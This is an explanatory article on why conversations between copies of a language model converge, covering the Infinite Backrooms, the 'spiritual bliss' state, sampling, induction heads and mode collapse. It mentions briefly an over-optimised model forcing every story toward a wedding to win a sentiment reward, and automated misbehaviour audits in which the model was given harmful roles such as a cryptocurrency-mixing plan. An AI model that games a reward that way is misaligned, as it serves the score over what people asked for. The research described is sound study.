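# Machine-learning explanations for why language-model self-dialogues converge

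## How self-dialogues are set up and where they end

A self-dialogue is a conversation in which a language model writes every message, usually as two copies of the same model answering each other. When such a conversation runs for dozens of turns, it tends to settle into a recognisable end state: repeated lines, farewells that never finish, spiritual language, or nearly empty messages. The technical explanations start from the facts that generated text tends to repeat itself, that a sampling setting controls how predictable the choice of words is, that the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant narrows its range of output, and that each message in a self-dialogue becomes part of the input for the next. Some enthusiasts have instead taken the stranger transcripts as evidence that consciousness is emerging in AI.

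### The loop

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its input, called the context, is all the text available to it at that moment, including any earlier messages. From the context it computes a probability for every token that could come next. In an example from *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (Shanahan and Singler, 2024), the word "there" gets a very high probability after "Once upon a time". The software draws one token from these probabilities, adds it to the context and runs the model again. It repeats this step several hundred times or more to produce a message of several hundred words.

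Developers train a language model in two stages. They first train it on an enormous body of text, which produces a base model that only continues whatever text it receives, in whatever voice that text suggests. In the second stage, called post-training, they use examples, preferences or rewards to turn the base model into an assistant that answers questions. A chatbot formats the conversation as a transcript with a label for each speaker, and feeds the whole transcript back to the model at every turn.

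A self-dialogue needs only a small change to this arrangement.

1. An experimenter writes the opening text. It may include a system prompt (standing instructions that sit before the conversation) for each model, and usually a first message.
2. The first model generates a reply from its context.
3. A program copies that reply into the second model's context, under the label that normally marks a human user.
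4. The second model generates a reply, and the program copies it back to the first model under the same label.
5. The cycle continues until it reaches a limit on turns or, if the experimenter has allowed for one, until a model outputs a stop signal.

In each copy's transcript, its own messages are labeled as the assistant's and the other copy's as the user's. Post-training prepared both copies to help a person, but no person takes part in the conversation.

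The k-th message is a random draw mₖ ~ P_θ( · | s, m₁, …, mₖ₋₁), where θ stands for the model's weights, the numbers fixed in training, and s for the instructions to the copy whose turn it is. Anything that pulls the conversation toward an end state has to act through the weights, the instructions, the rule for drawing tokens or the accumulated messages. As Shanahan and Singler point out about the chatbots of early 2024, the model does not learn during a conversation, and no computation happens between turns. If two copies seem to have developed a private ritual by turn 25, it is stored only in the transcript.

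### Artifact and disposition

An attractor state is a pattern of text that conversations reach from many starting points and then seldom leave. The term does not imply a cause, and there are two competing kinds of explanation. The pattern may be an artifact of the set-up (the sampling settings, the prompts, the loop), in which case it reveals little about the model's behaviour elsewhere. Or it may reflect a disposition, which is a stable tendency of a particular model that shows up across different settings.

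A pattern in a self-dialogue can come partly from the model's disposition and partly from the setup. Suppose two copies of a model spend twenty turns saying goodbye. The warmth may well be a disposition if the model also closes ordinary chats warmly, but the goodbyes go on for twenty turns because a program keeps requesting another message. Experimenters can separate these causes only by changing one and holding the rest fixed, and the best-known collection of self-dialogues was not designed to do this.

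### Infinite Backrooms

Andy Ayrey, a designer, built the Infinite Backrooms site with copies of Claude 3 Opus, as Daily Dot reported. He had been having long conversations with the model about consciousness and similar subjects, and he automated them partly to free up his evenings. Anthropic had released the Claude 3 models in early March 2024, and Ayrey posted a link to the site on 19 March, according to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms* entry, which is still under review.

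According to Blake Dodge (2025), writing for the media outlet Pirate Wires, Ayrey prompted one copy with themes of self-awareness and consciousness, while the other simulated a computer. The two copies interacted through an imaginary command line, a text window in which a user types commands and a machine prints the results. One copy typed the commands and the other made up the results.

The prompt for the imaginary machine came from a "world building sim" text that another user had published four days before the launch. Shanahan and Singler print a prompt inspired by the same source, which they used in one of their conversations with Claude 3 Opus. The prompt describes the assistant as "in a CLI mood today" (CLI is short for command-line interface) and the human as dealing with the base model in "god mode".

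Know Your Meme quotes an opening message that invites the copy at the keyboard to explore the boundaries of its cognition. The message adds that another Claude found the experience "quite expansive and illuminating" and offers a stop signal in case "things get too intense". The entry says this copy is in its default state, but that is hard to reconcile with a message that in effect tells the model what sort of story comes next.

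Know Your Meme counted more than 200 conversations in the project's early weeks, with surreal talk about consciousness, references to Buddhist scripture and esoteric verse. In one, an apocalyptic "eschaton" came up within a few turns. A year later, Ayrey put the total at 9,000. He told Dodge that in about a third of them, the models converged on ideas from Hinduism, Taoism and Buddhism. They simulated evaporating into the void, or tried to fuse and finish each other's sentences. One pair invented a religion around an obscene image from the early internet. The figure of a third is Ayrey's own estimate, with no published criterion, and it implies that some 6,000 conversations did not converge on those ideas. Neither account gives a sampling temperature, the setting that controls how random the choice of tokens is.

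### Claude Opus 4 with almost no prompt

Anthropic ran a much simpler version and reported it in the system card for Claude Opus 4, the document of test results released with the model in May 2025. Its researchers connected two copies of the model and gave them open-ended prompts such as "You have complete freedom". They analysed 200 conversations of 30 turns each.

In 90 to 100% of interactions, the copies quickly turned to consciousness and the nature of their own existence. The conversations then moved to profuse mutual gratitude, and later to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, messages made of emoji, and "silence" in the form of blank space. Anthropic named this the "spiritual bliss" attractor state and wrote that it emerged without intentional training.

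The vocabulary was uniform across the 200 conversations. "Consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average. "Eternal" appeared in 99.5% of them, about 54 times on average, and "dance" in 99%, about 60 times. But all the conversations began from similar invitations, so the counts are better evidence that such invitations reliably lead to similar conversations than that many different openings would.

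However one interprets spiritual bliss, the emoji use in one transcript looks like ordinary repetition. The spiral emoji appeared in only 16.5% of the 200 transcripts, yet it averaged 15 uses per transcript across all of them, or about 3,000 in total. A single transcript contained 2,725 of these, about nine-tenths of the total, presumably in long unbroken runs.

Anthropic also changed the set-up in a revealing way. When the copies could end the conversation at any time, they did so after about seven turns. They still discussed consciousness and still thanked each other, but they typically stopped before the spiritual language, the emoji and the silence. The opening phases thus have the better claim to be dispositions of Claude Opus 4, because they arise with or without an exit. The later phases seem to need a loop that goes on asking for text after the conversation has reached a natural close.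 (The comparison is not perfectly clean, since telling a model that it may leave also changes its instructions.)

In Anthropic's automated tests for misbehaviour, the model had a specific task or role, sometimes a harmful one, and the conversation still entered the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13% of cases. In one example, a plan involving darknet nodes and cryptocurrency mixing ended in Zen-like verse. Since the pattern persisted despite the change of subject, open-ended prompts alone don't explain it. But the other party was an automated auditor, so the feedback loop was still there, and 13% is far below the rate in free conversation.

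### Later Claude models

Anthropic has since repeated the experiment and reported the results in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. *Open-Ended Self-Interactions*, a summary of those results, lists seven models, each with 200 conversations of 30 turns. The seed instructions were variations on "You may act freely in this open-ended context". A dash in the table marks a figure missing from the summary.

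| Model | Most common topic | Notable end state |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consciousness, about 72% | – |
| Claude Opus 4 | Consciousness, about 35% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | – | Bliss, 32% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | The conversation itself, about 50% | Single emoji, about 65% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Performativity, about 46% | Single emoji, 57% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | – | Single emoji, 66% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Uncertainty, about 50% | Circular talk about ending, 55% |

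The 35% for Claude Opus 4 looks low beside the 90 to 100% in the earlier card, probably because the later analysis has separate headings for uncertainty and introspection, which the earlier card would have counted together with consciousness.

The bliss state disappears from the 4.5 generation onward. The loop and the style of prompt stayed roughly the same while the weights changed, so the particular ending depends heavily on the model. The conversations still tend to become repetitive or very short. In four of the seven models, more than half of them dwindled to single emoji or went round in circles. Emoji and near-silence had also been the last stage of the bliss conversations in 2025. Messages can apparently shrink to almost nothing without any spiritual content beforehand, which suggests that the shrinking and the mysticism have separate causes.

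A typical self-dialogue between two copies of Claude Mythos Preview opens with one copy raising uncertainty about its own experience and asking for an unrehearsed answer. In the middle, the copies often write something together, such as a sonnet on recursion. They exchange thanks and try to conclude, then have a coherent but circular discussion of why they cannot stop, which is the oddest usual ending of the set. Anthropic also reports that the same model, in automated welfare interviews, stated a preference for being able to end conversations, although the interview questions had raised the subject. The simplest reading of the circular endings is that the copies are describing their situation accurately, since the set-up requires 30 turns and the conversation runs out of material earlier.

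The effect can also occur between models from different companies. The blog post *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* describes a conversation between Claude Sonnet 4 and Moonshot's Kimi K2 that began with the nature of consciousness and escalated into ever more ornate talk of "cosmic comedy". This is a single anecdote, but it fits the post's general observation that two models with no instructions and no source of variety soon elaborate on the same thing over and over.

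### The prompt as a separate cause

In a July 2025 interview with the magazine Asterisk, Sam Bowman, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, describes trying to draw out surprising behaviour like that in the Infinite Backrooms transcripts (Bowman and Fish, in *Claude Finds God*). He knew those transcripts as end-times prophecy styled like a computer terminal, and not particularly blissful. He seeded a batch of conversations with instructions in the same spirit but got "almost none of that", while the bliss pattern "was just showing up everywhere". His colleague Kyle Fish had assumed that bliss also needed a good deal of steering, but he changed his mind when it followed from prompts he had written to steer as little as possible.

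Bowman's result counts against the idea that any two copies of Claude will drift into Backrooms material if nobody interferes, but it is weaker evidence about what does produce that material. He adapted prompts he had seen online rather than copying them, and ran them in Anthropic's existing test software. He gives no counts. The model probably differed too, since the interview concerns the Claude 4 generation and Ayrey had used Claude 3 Opus. Bowman warns that the two Opus models differ in so many aspects of their training that comparing them explains little. The material could depend on Ayrey's exact wording, the older model, or both.

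The two bodies of text also differ less sharply than Bowman describes. If Ayrey's estimate is right, thousands of Backrooms conversations arrived at the same Eastern religious ideas as the bliss transcripts. The Backrooms are distinguished by the terminal, the mock commands and the air of forbidden revelation, all of which come from the prompts.

A prompt can matter so much because the instructions s stay in the context for every token of every message, so they keep influencing the model after the first reply. Post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions. A request to play an all-powerful computer sets a genre, and each reply in that genre adds more text of the same kind to the context.

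Shanahan and Singler describe two long conversations that Shanahan held with Claude 3 Opus in March 2024. One opened with a whispered request for a story and became a measured philosophical discussion. The other opened with the command-line prompt and became ecstatic, with god-like speeches in capital letters. The model imitated even small details of Shanahan's text. When he left out the stage direction "whispers", the reply had no whisper either. As the human participant, he pushed hard in both conversations, at one point typing "Go deeper!", so the opening prompts cannot fully explain what followed. Shanahan and Singler say that establishing the prompts' influence would take a systematic study. Still, the model was the same in both conversations, so apart from chance in the sampling, only the supplied text can account for the difference.

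The prompts do not explain why Claude Opus 4's self-dialogues turn to gratitude and Sanskrit, because in the open-ended tests they gave the model freedom and did not ask for either. The cause must lie in the model's weights and the loop in which it responds to its own output. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) attributes the convergence to a slight bias in the model that grows with every exchange.

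## Repetition in generated text and the effect of temperature

A language model can fall into a loop even when it is generating text alone. Researchers found this problem years before anyone left two chatbots talking to each other, and they call it neural text degeneration. Generated text tends to become bland or repetitive, especially when the software always picks the most likely next token.

### The likeliest text is unlike human text

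The standard account comes from Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*. They gave GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI base model with 762 million parameters, the opening words of web documents. The model wrote 5,000 passages of up to 200 tokens with each of several decoding methods (rules for choosing tokens from the model's probabilities). A passage counted as repetitive if it ended with at least three consecutive copies of the same phrase. The last column gives perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing among at each step.

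| Text | Repetitive passages | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.28% | 12.4 |
| Greedy: always the likeliest token | 73.66% | 1.5 |
| Beam search: the likeliest of 16 running candidates | 28.94% | 1.5 |
| Pure sampling: a draw from all tokens | 0.22% | 22.7 |
| Draw from the 40 likeliest tokens | 0.78% | 6.9 |
| The same, at temperature 0.7 | 8.86% | 3.5 |
| Nucleus sampling, p = 0.95 | 0.36% | 13.1 |

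Greedy decoding looped in almost three-quarters of passages. The model assigns looping text a higher probability than human text, so the loops are not a search error. People seldom write a run of highly predictable words. They repeatedly switch to less likely, more informative ones, and Holtzman and colleagues conjecture that this is because speakers avoid stating the obvious.

Pure sampling stopped the loops but produced nonsense, because tens of thousands of tokens each have a tiny probability and together they come up often enough to make a passage incoherent. Nucleus sampling removes these unlikely tokens. It ranks all tokens by probability, keeps the smallest set of top-ranked tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p, rescales those probabilities to sum to one and draws from that set. With candidates at 60%, 25%, 12%, 2% and 1% and p = 0.95, it keeps the first three. Finlayson,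 Koller and colleagues later proved in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) that discarding tokens below a suitable threshold can guarantee that every remaining token has a nonzero probability in the true distribution of text.

### Each repetition makes the next more likely

Holtzman and colleagues also found that a phrase becomes more probable each time it repeats. The effect held for the vast majority of phrases they tried, even random ones.

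In *Learning to Break the Loop*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) trained a 750-million-parameter model on Wikipedia text, fed it a sentence repeated 100 times, and recorded each token's probability at each repetition. They did this with 1,000 sentences from Wikipedia, 1,000 from books and 1,000 strings of random words. More than 90% of tokens were more probable the second time the sentence appeared than the first. The probabilities then rose almost without interruption until they levelled off. Consecutive repeated sentences make up only about 0.02% of the Wikipedia corpus, so the model is unlikely to have learned this behaviour by imitating them.

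With repetition, the probability of a sentence rose faster and higher if the sentence was more likely to begin with. When two copies of one model talk, nearly all the text in the context is text the model assigns high probability, so it is the most prone to this reinforcement. A human participant would keep adding sentences to which the model assigns lower probability.

Xu and colleagues also removed much of this tendency by fine-tuning the model on artificially repeated sentences, with a penalty that taught it to give a sentence a lower probability at each repeat. The model then wrote less repetitive text without getting worse at prediction. Self-reinforcement is therefore learned, and its strength can vary with training.

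### How a model copies

Induction heads do much of the copying. They are a type of attention head, a component that carries information from earlier tokens to the current position. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research into how models work internally, explains the mechanism with the sequence A B C A B, where the natural next token is C.

1. In an early layer, a "previous-token head" adds to each position a trace of the token before it. The position of C now carries the information that B preceded it.
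2. At the second B, an induction head in a later layer searches for a position with a trace of B, and finds C.
3. The head raises the score of C as the next token.

Once the model has generated C, the same circuit looks up whatever followed C last time, so one match can lead the model to repeat a whole passage. In small models, disabling induction heads makes the model worse at picking up patterns from the context. A model needs this ability to keep a character's name consistent, for example, but the same ability causes looping when nothing limits it. Larger models implement it in more complicated ways.

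However, copying does not explain how a loop starts. Mahaut and Franzon (2025), in *Repetitions are not all alike*, gave Pythia models the first 50 characters of each of 16,000 human-written sentences. Under greedy decoding, 82% of the continuations ended in a cycle. They compared these spontaneous loops with loops they induced by showing the model the same phrase twice. The output was identical, but the model produced it differently. In spontaneous loops, the model's confidence was high from the first cycle, and many attention heads each contributed a little to the repetition. In induced loops, its confidence started low and rose quickly. Two heads were active in both kinds of loop, but in spontaneous loops they reached full strength only around the second cycle. Mahaut and Franzon suggest that the first few repeats, however they arise, supply a pattern that the copying circuit then continues.

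*Resource Consumption Threats in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a similar division. It summarises a theory called "induction head toxicity", in which induction heads come to dominate the output over other heads. It also describes a cruder fallback in which attention collapses onto uninformative tokens such as line breaks.

Researchers have not settled how much of this repetition comes from repetitive training text. *What a Cross-Model Fixed-Point Census Can and Cannot Arbitrate About Repetition* (Vera Zúñiga, 2026) discusses an experiment in which Li and colleagues trained GPT-2 on more and less repetitive data and found that more repetitive data led to more repetitive output. Vera Zúñiga compared 17 already trained models by starting each from random pairs of tokens and always taking the most likely next token, with only the last two tokens as context. Pythia ended up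 repeating a single token forever from 43% of starts, while GPT-Neo, which is of similar size and was trained on the same text, did so from 5%. Training text alone therefore does not determine how often a model repeats itself, at least on this narrow measure, and the results change greatly when even a nine-token prompt comes first.

### What temperature does

A model computes a raw score, or logit, for every token. Temperature T enters when the software converts the logits z into probabilities:

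p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A low temperature stretches the differences between tokens and a high one shrinks them. Suppose that only two tokens are in play, and that the one continuing a loop leads the one breaking it by 4 logits. The odds of continuing are then exp(4/T) to 1. For a loop of ten tokens with the same lead at each:

| Temperature | Odds of continuing at each token | Chance of completing the loop once | Chance of completing it ten times |
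|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2,981 to 1 | 99.7% | 97% |
| 1 | 55 to 1 | 83% | 16% |
| 2 | 7 to 1 | 28% | about 3 in a million |

The last column assumes that the lead stays at 4 logits, which self-reinforcement makes unlikely. If a few repeats widen it to 8, the odds at temperature 1 become 2,981 to 1, the same as at temperature 0.5 with a lead of 4. Temperature therefore has most of its effect early, before a loop has strengthened. Nucleus sampling can make a loop harder to escape. With a lead of 4 at temperature 1, the looping token already holds 98% of the probability, so setting p = 0.95 removes the alternative and the loop is certain to continue.

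Real vocabularies contain many unlikely tokens, which become a problem at high temperatures. If 50,000 further tokens each trail the most likely token by 15 logits, their combined probability at temperature 1 is about 1.5% of that token's. At temperature 2 it is 28 times that token's, and the text becomes incoherent.

*Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (2025) finds that current models that write out long chains of reasoning still loop at low temperature, returning repeatedly to the same one or two paths. A higher temperature reduces the looping by making the model explore, but does not correct the underlying errors in learning. According to *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026), developers usually recommend temperatures between 0.6 and 1, partly to reduce looping.

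### Two base models in conversation

*Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact* (Maiti, Nimmagadda et al., 2025) reports the most direct test of degeneration in a two-model loop. The researchers connected two base models from different developers, Mistral Nemo (12 billion parameters) and Llama 2 (13 billion), with no system prompt and no post-training. Each model saw only the other's last output, which was at most 50 tokens long and sampled at temperature 0.7 with nucleus sampling at p = 0.95. They ran 50 conversations of 25 turns, each starting from a different seed sentence taken from novels, news, Wikipedia or scientific papers, or generated by GPT-4o.

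The researchers read the transcripts themselves and judged that 35 of the 50 fell into repetition. The repetition began at widely varying points, and the type of seed made no obvious difference. One conversation began with railway stations at night, moved on to coffee shops, and got stuck on a list of local businesses that the speaker likes to visit. Some of the other 15 changed subject abruptly, for example to computer code.

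Neither model had been trained as an assistant, so a tendency to please the user cannot be the cause. The models also had different weights, so a loop can pass from one to the other through the text alone. Because the context was so short, the loop had to persist through whatever fitted into the last message. But the set-up favoured loops. At temperature 0.7, if the software applies temperature first, a looping token that leads its only rival by little more than 2 logits is the only one nucleus sampling can pick. The 50-token limit also cut messages off mid-sentence, which encourages a model to continue the same pattern. Maiti and colleagues tried no other temperature or length and ran no single-model control, so the 70% figure is weak evidence about chatbots that can see the full transcript.

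### Three assistants over a thousand rounds

In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger experiment with assistant models. Three named copies of a model received a prompt with the words "You exist in an infinite space with no constraints or rules". They spoke in random order, and a fourth model decided which of them received each message. Each copy had its recent messages in context and a searchable memory of older ones. The standard temperature was 0.9. Five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, each completed three runs of 1,000 rounds.

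Kong and colleagues converted each ten-round block of text into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. They measured the cosine distance, which is 0 for embeddings that point the same way, between each block and the first. The distance rose early and levelled off. Over the last 500 rounds it averaged only 0.19, although the vocabulary kept growing, a pattern they call semantic collapse.

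The human comparison used six open questions from Reddit, which four models also discussed for 20,000 tokens each. The human threads moved further from their starting point (0.51 against 0.37) and covered a wider range of meanings at any one time. A Reddit thread is an imperfect match, because dozens of people answer the question separately and need not respond to one another. Adjusting for the number of contributors reduced the gap in distance only slightly, from 0.14 to 0.13, but a statistical adjustment can't replace data from an actual conversation among three people.

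They then tried 13 kinds of intervention, mostly with three runs of 200 rounds per model.

| Change | Effect on the range of meaning |
|---|---|
| Temperature between 0 and 2 | No reliable gain |
| Messages of up to 1,500 tokens, not 200 | No reliable gain |
| Decoding that penalises resemblance to recent messages | Separate runs came out more alike |
| No long-term memory | Separate runs came out more alike |
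| More varied selection of memories | No reliable gain |
| Other prompts and personas | No reliable gain |
| Three different models together | No reliable gain |
| Models tuned to refuse less | No reliable gain |
| Internal steering against excessive agreement | No reliable gain |
| Reinforcement learning that rewards diversity | Runs moved apart, into different kinds of nonsense |
| One, five or ten agents | No reliable gain |
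| Two other simulation frameworks | No reliable gain |
| Unrelated text inserted every 30 rounds | Temporary shifts |

The finding of "no reliable gain" is weak because each condition had only three runs. A prompt that told the copies to avoid repeating themselves increased the distance in all four models tested, by 0.02 to 0.09. One of the alternative frameworks increased it by 0.20 in Phi-4, a Microsoft model. Neither result was statistically significant, but 0.20 is as large as the average late distance in the main experiment. The data support the claim that no intervention worked dependably across models, but some may still help.

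The single-model control is more informative. Kong and colleagues removed the other agents, and all mention of them, and let one copy continue from its own output. The distance again rose early, and then its growth slowed. The pattern apparently doesn't require a partner, which fits an explanation based on text generation better than one based on social behaviour between the copies.

Kong and colleagues also looked for induction-head activity by feeding the transcripts to Llama 3 8B. They examined 759 places where a token recurred after earlier having one dominant continuation. The model ranked that continuation first in 61% of cases. On average, its logit exceeded those of the less common continuations by 3.9, almost the same gap as in the worked example above. The heads' attention to the earlier passage rose and fell with this gap, and strengthened modestly over the conversation. This shows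 copying within the transcripts, but induction heads also copy in ordinary text. The researchers did not run human conversations through the model for comparison, or switch off the heads to see whether the narrowing stopped.

### Gibberish at temperature 2

In the temperature sweep, Phi-4's vocabulary grew 36-fold between temperature 0 and 2, while its average distance from the opening fell from 0.15 to 0.02. The distance between separate runs fell from 0.45 to 0.02. GPT-4-mini behaved similarly. Taken literally, these distances imply that the noisiest conversations were the most alike in meaning.

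The collapse in distances at temperature 2 is more likely due to noise. The published samples at that temperature are jumbles of word fragments, code and several scripts. An embedding of ten rounds of such text probably captures little more than that the text is jumbled, so different samples end up with similar embeddings. Kong and colleagues checked their measure by having two other models rate the similarity of 200 pairs of passages without seeing the distances, and the ratings agreed well with the embeddings. But all the pairs came from standard runs, so the check does not cover gibberish. Kong and colleagues also caution against concluding that a higher temperature generally reduces diversity, and the distances showed no comparable collapse in DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-5.6 Luna.

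The temperatures at which the text stayed coherent provide better evidence. Between 0 and 1.2, changing the temperature did not reliably change how far a run moved from its opening. If ordinary low-temperature looping caused the convergence, raising the temperature from 0 to 0.9 should have made a clear difference.

Distance from the opening is a limited measure even for coherent text. It is low both for conversations that circle their first topic and for those that explore it in depth, and high for conversations that move to a new subject and get stuck there. The distance can also plateau while a conversation keeps changing topic, if each new topic is about as far from the opening as the last. A low score shows that a run stayed near its opening, but an attractor state is one that conversations reach from many different openings.

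Two further measures avoid the problem by ignoring the opening. The Vendi score, which estimates how many distinct meanings a sample of text contains, fell only slightly, from 0.716 in the first third of the runs to 0.696 in the last. A topic model, which groups words that tend to occur together, showed a clearer decline, with the effective number of topics per ten rounds falling from 2.4 to 1.6. So the conversations did narrow, though "collapse" is a strong word for it. Conversations from different models also stayed distinguishable. A classifier trained on short runs identified the model behind 97% of the rounds, and its accuracy did not decline over time.

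### Exact loops and new wording

Degeneration explains verbatim loops well. Self-reinforcement and induction heads would produce runs like the thousands of spiral emoji in a single Claude Opus 4 transcript. They would also produce the text about local businesses in the experiment by Maiti and colleagues, which repeats the same wording with one word changed.

Self-reinforcing repetition is a poorer explanation for conversations in which the same idea keeps returning in new words, such as twenty different farewells, or the runs by Kong and colleagues in which vocabulary grew while the range of topics narrowed. Xu and colleagues measured reinforcement only for exact repeats, and the basic induction circuit matches particular tokens. Temperature also works differently here. Suppose that twenty possible next words would each continue a goodbye, each with a probability of 4.75%, and one word with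 a probability of 5% would change the subject. The odds of staying with the goodbye are 19 to 1 at temperature 1, about 18 to 1 at 0.5 and about 19.5 to 1 at 2. Temperature changes which farewell comes next but hardly affects whether one does, because all 21 words have nearly equal probabilities. The 95% total probability of continuing the goodbye comes from the model's weights and the conversation so far.

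## How post-training narrows what a model says

An assistant model often gives nearly the same answer each time it is asked a question, even when many answers would be acceptable. Researchers call this mode collapse, a term they borrowed from work on an older kind of image generator. The behavior usually appears after post-training. *Generative AI mode collapse* lists odd side effects, including models refusing to write unrhymed poetry.

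### Janus's examples

*Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), by Janus, a pseudonymous researcher then at the AI company Conjecture, popularised the term "mode collapse" for language models. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following model text-davinci-002. When asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there is no one answer, even at temperature 1, and many tokens in the reply had a probability above 99%. The base model's replies varied widely.

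Janus also asked for a random integer between 0 and 100. The base model spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight lean toward 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. Rewording the prompt changed the favoured number and its probability, which ranged from about 10% to 70%. When the prompt asked for a roll of a fair die, the model still favoured the highest number. But when the prompt imitated a Python session, the distribution became much flatter, so the model could still produce varied numbers if the prompt had the right format.

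Janus argued that a lower temperature could not produce this pattern. Temperature never changes which token ranks first, so lowering it far enough would make the base model answer 42 every time, rather than 97. Raising the temperature of text-davinci-002 did not restore variety. Its answers about bugs hardly changed at 1.4 and became incoherent at 1.9.

*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) reports a more severe version. On prompts that call for an even spread over several options, more than 94% of calls returned the same option. In some cases the most likely option led by more than 14 logits, or odds of over a million to one. Sampling at a temperature of 2 would still leave the odds at about 1,100 to 1.

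Janus then tested whether the stock answer about bugs was an attractor by changing words partway through and letting the model continue at temperature 0. The continuation stayed consistent with the new wording for as long as necessary, then usually returned to the stock ending, once word for word. Janus found nothing similar in the base model, even at low temperature. Base models can loop under greedy decoding, but they get stuck on whatever phrase they happen to reach, while text-davinci-002 kept returning to one particular conclusion.

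The most extreme example is an anecdote that Paul Christiano, formerly of OpenAI, told Janus. OpenAI had accidentally overtrained a GPT model to maximise a positive-sentiment score from a second model. OpenAI tried only openings from fiction, and the model steered every story to a wedding party. The plot usually got there plausibly, but at least once the model inserted a section break and began an unrelated story about a wedding. This probably happened because the sentiment score did not depend on the prompt, so the same subject scored highest whatever the opening. A reward for answering the question would favour different text for different questions.

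### The correction

Janus originally blamed RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, in the post's title. In RLHF, developers train a reward model to predict which outputs people will rate highly, and then train the language model to produce outputs that score well. Janus later learned that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 this way, and announced the mistake in *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*. OpenAI had used the same human feedback data in a "similar but slightly different" method, which it later described as supervised fine-tuning. The model learned to imitate answers written by people and model outputs that had received top marks.

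Janus's measurements still hold, but they are evidence about training a model to imitate highly rated answers. A follow-up post from March 2023, *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, found more collapse in text-davinci-002 than in RLHF models, some of which had more varied outputs than base models. Its experiments were early, and reward training can also cause collapse. Besides the wedding parties, Janus cites a summariser that OpenAI had over-trained against a model of human preferences. Nearly all its summaries followed one template, including the same typos.

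### The effect of a reward

Reward training normally includes a penalty for moving away from the reference model, which is usually the model as it stood before this stage. Training then tries to maximise

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here r(y) is the reward for output y, π is the model in training and π_ref is the reference model. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the two models' probabilities differ, and β sets the strength of the penalty. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) derives the best possible solution:

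π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Z is a constant that makes the probabilities sum to one. It cancels when we compare two outputs, a and b:

π*(a)/π*(b) = π_ref(a)/π_ref(b) · exp((r(a) − r(b))/β)

If β is 0.2, a reward advantage of 1 multiplies the odds of an answer by exp(5), or about 148. If the reference model gives an answer a 1% chance, and that answer scores one point more than every alternative, fully optimizing the objective would raise its chance to about 60%.

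| β | Factor on the odds | New probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 2.7% |
| 0.5 | 7.4 | 6.9% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 60% |
| 0.1 | 22,026 | 99.6% |

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* concludes that the penalty prevents mode collapse, because it keeps the probability of every output the reference model could produce above zero. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, call collapse the natural consequence of optimising this objective correctly. The two papers differ mostly in what they mean by "collapse". In the last row of the table, for example, the answers that used to make up 99% of the output all remain possible, but together they now make up less than half a percent of it.

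If two answers receive the same reward, the formula keeps the ratio of their probabilities the same as in the reference model, so it does not spread probability more evenly between them.

Human ratings also add a bias. *Verbalized Sampling* finds that annotators systematically favour familiar text, which it calls typicality bias. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports that annotators prefer answers to which a base model assigns high probability, even when the alternatives are equally correct, and that collecting more ratings does not remove the effect. If the reward includes a term α log π_ref(y), the formula raises the reference probability to the power 1 + α/β. With α at 0.1 and β at 0.2, the power is 1.5, so an answer that was 100 times likelier than another becomes 1,000 times likelier. This resembles lowering the temperature over whole answers, but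 the rest of the reward can also change how the answers rank by probability, which temperature cannot do.

The formula describes the ideal end point of training, which actual training may not reach. Collapse is not inevitable either, since *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* also finds models whose outputs are more varied than the data they should match.

### Measuring the loss of variety

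*LLM Probability Concentration* (Yang, Li and Holtzman, 2025) measured the branching factor, which is the effective number of plausible next tokens at each step. In the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families, post-training cut it by a factor of two to five overall, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. If those values held for ten tokens, the number of plausible openings would fall from about 62 billion to about six. Every turn in a self-dialogue starts a new reply, so this narrowing may recur throughout the conversation.

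The branching factor also tended to fall as a reply grew longer. Yang and colleagues attribute this decline mainly to the model conditioning on its own text, separately from post-training. Unexpected text in the context raised the branching factor again. When they started a base model's reply with a typical assistant phrase, the branching factor dropped quickly. They suggest that post-training mostly steers a model toward predictable continuations that the base model could already produce.

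Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied when models lose variety in their outputs. They used OLMo 3, an open model whose developers publish checkpoints (saved copies) from every stage of training. Its Think version reasons at length before answering, and its Instruct version answers directly. For each prompt in 15 tasks, the researchers generated 16 outputs from the 7-billion-parameter models and measured how much the outputs differed in meaning. Preference training here means direct preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. The figures are percentages of the base model's variety.

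| Version | Supervised fine-tuning | Preference training | Reinforcement learning | Variety left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Think | −62 | −4 | +4 | 38 |
| Instruct | −38 | −23 | −5 | 34 |

Both versions went through the same kinds of stages, but with different data. The supervised examples for Think came from only two other models, while those for Instruct came from a broader mix. Models that skipped the first two stages and went straight to reinforcement learning kept 93%.

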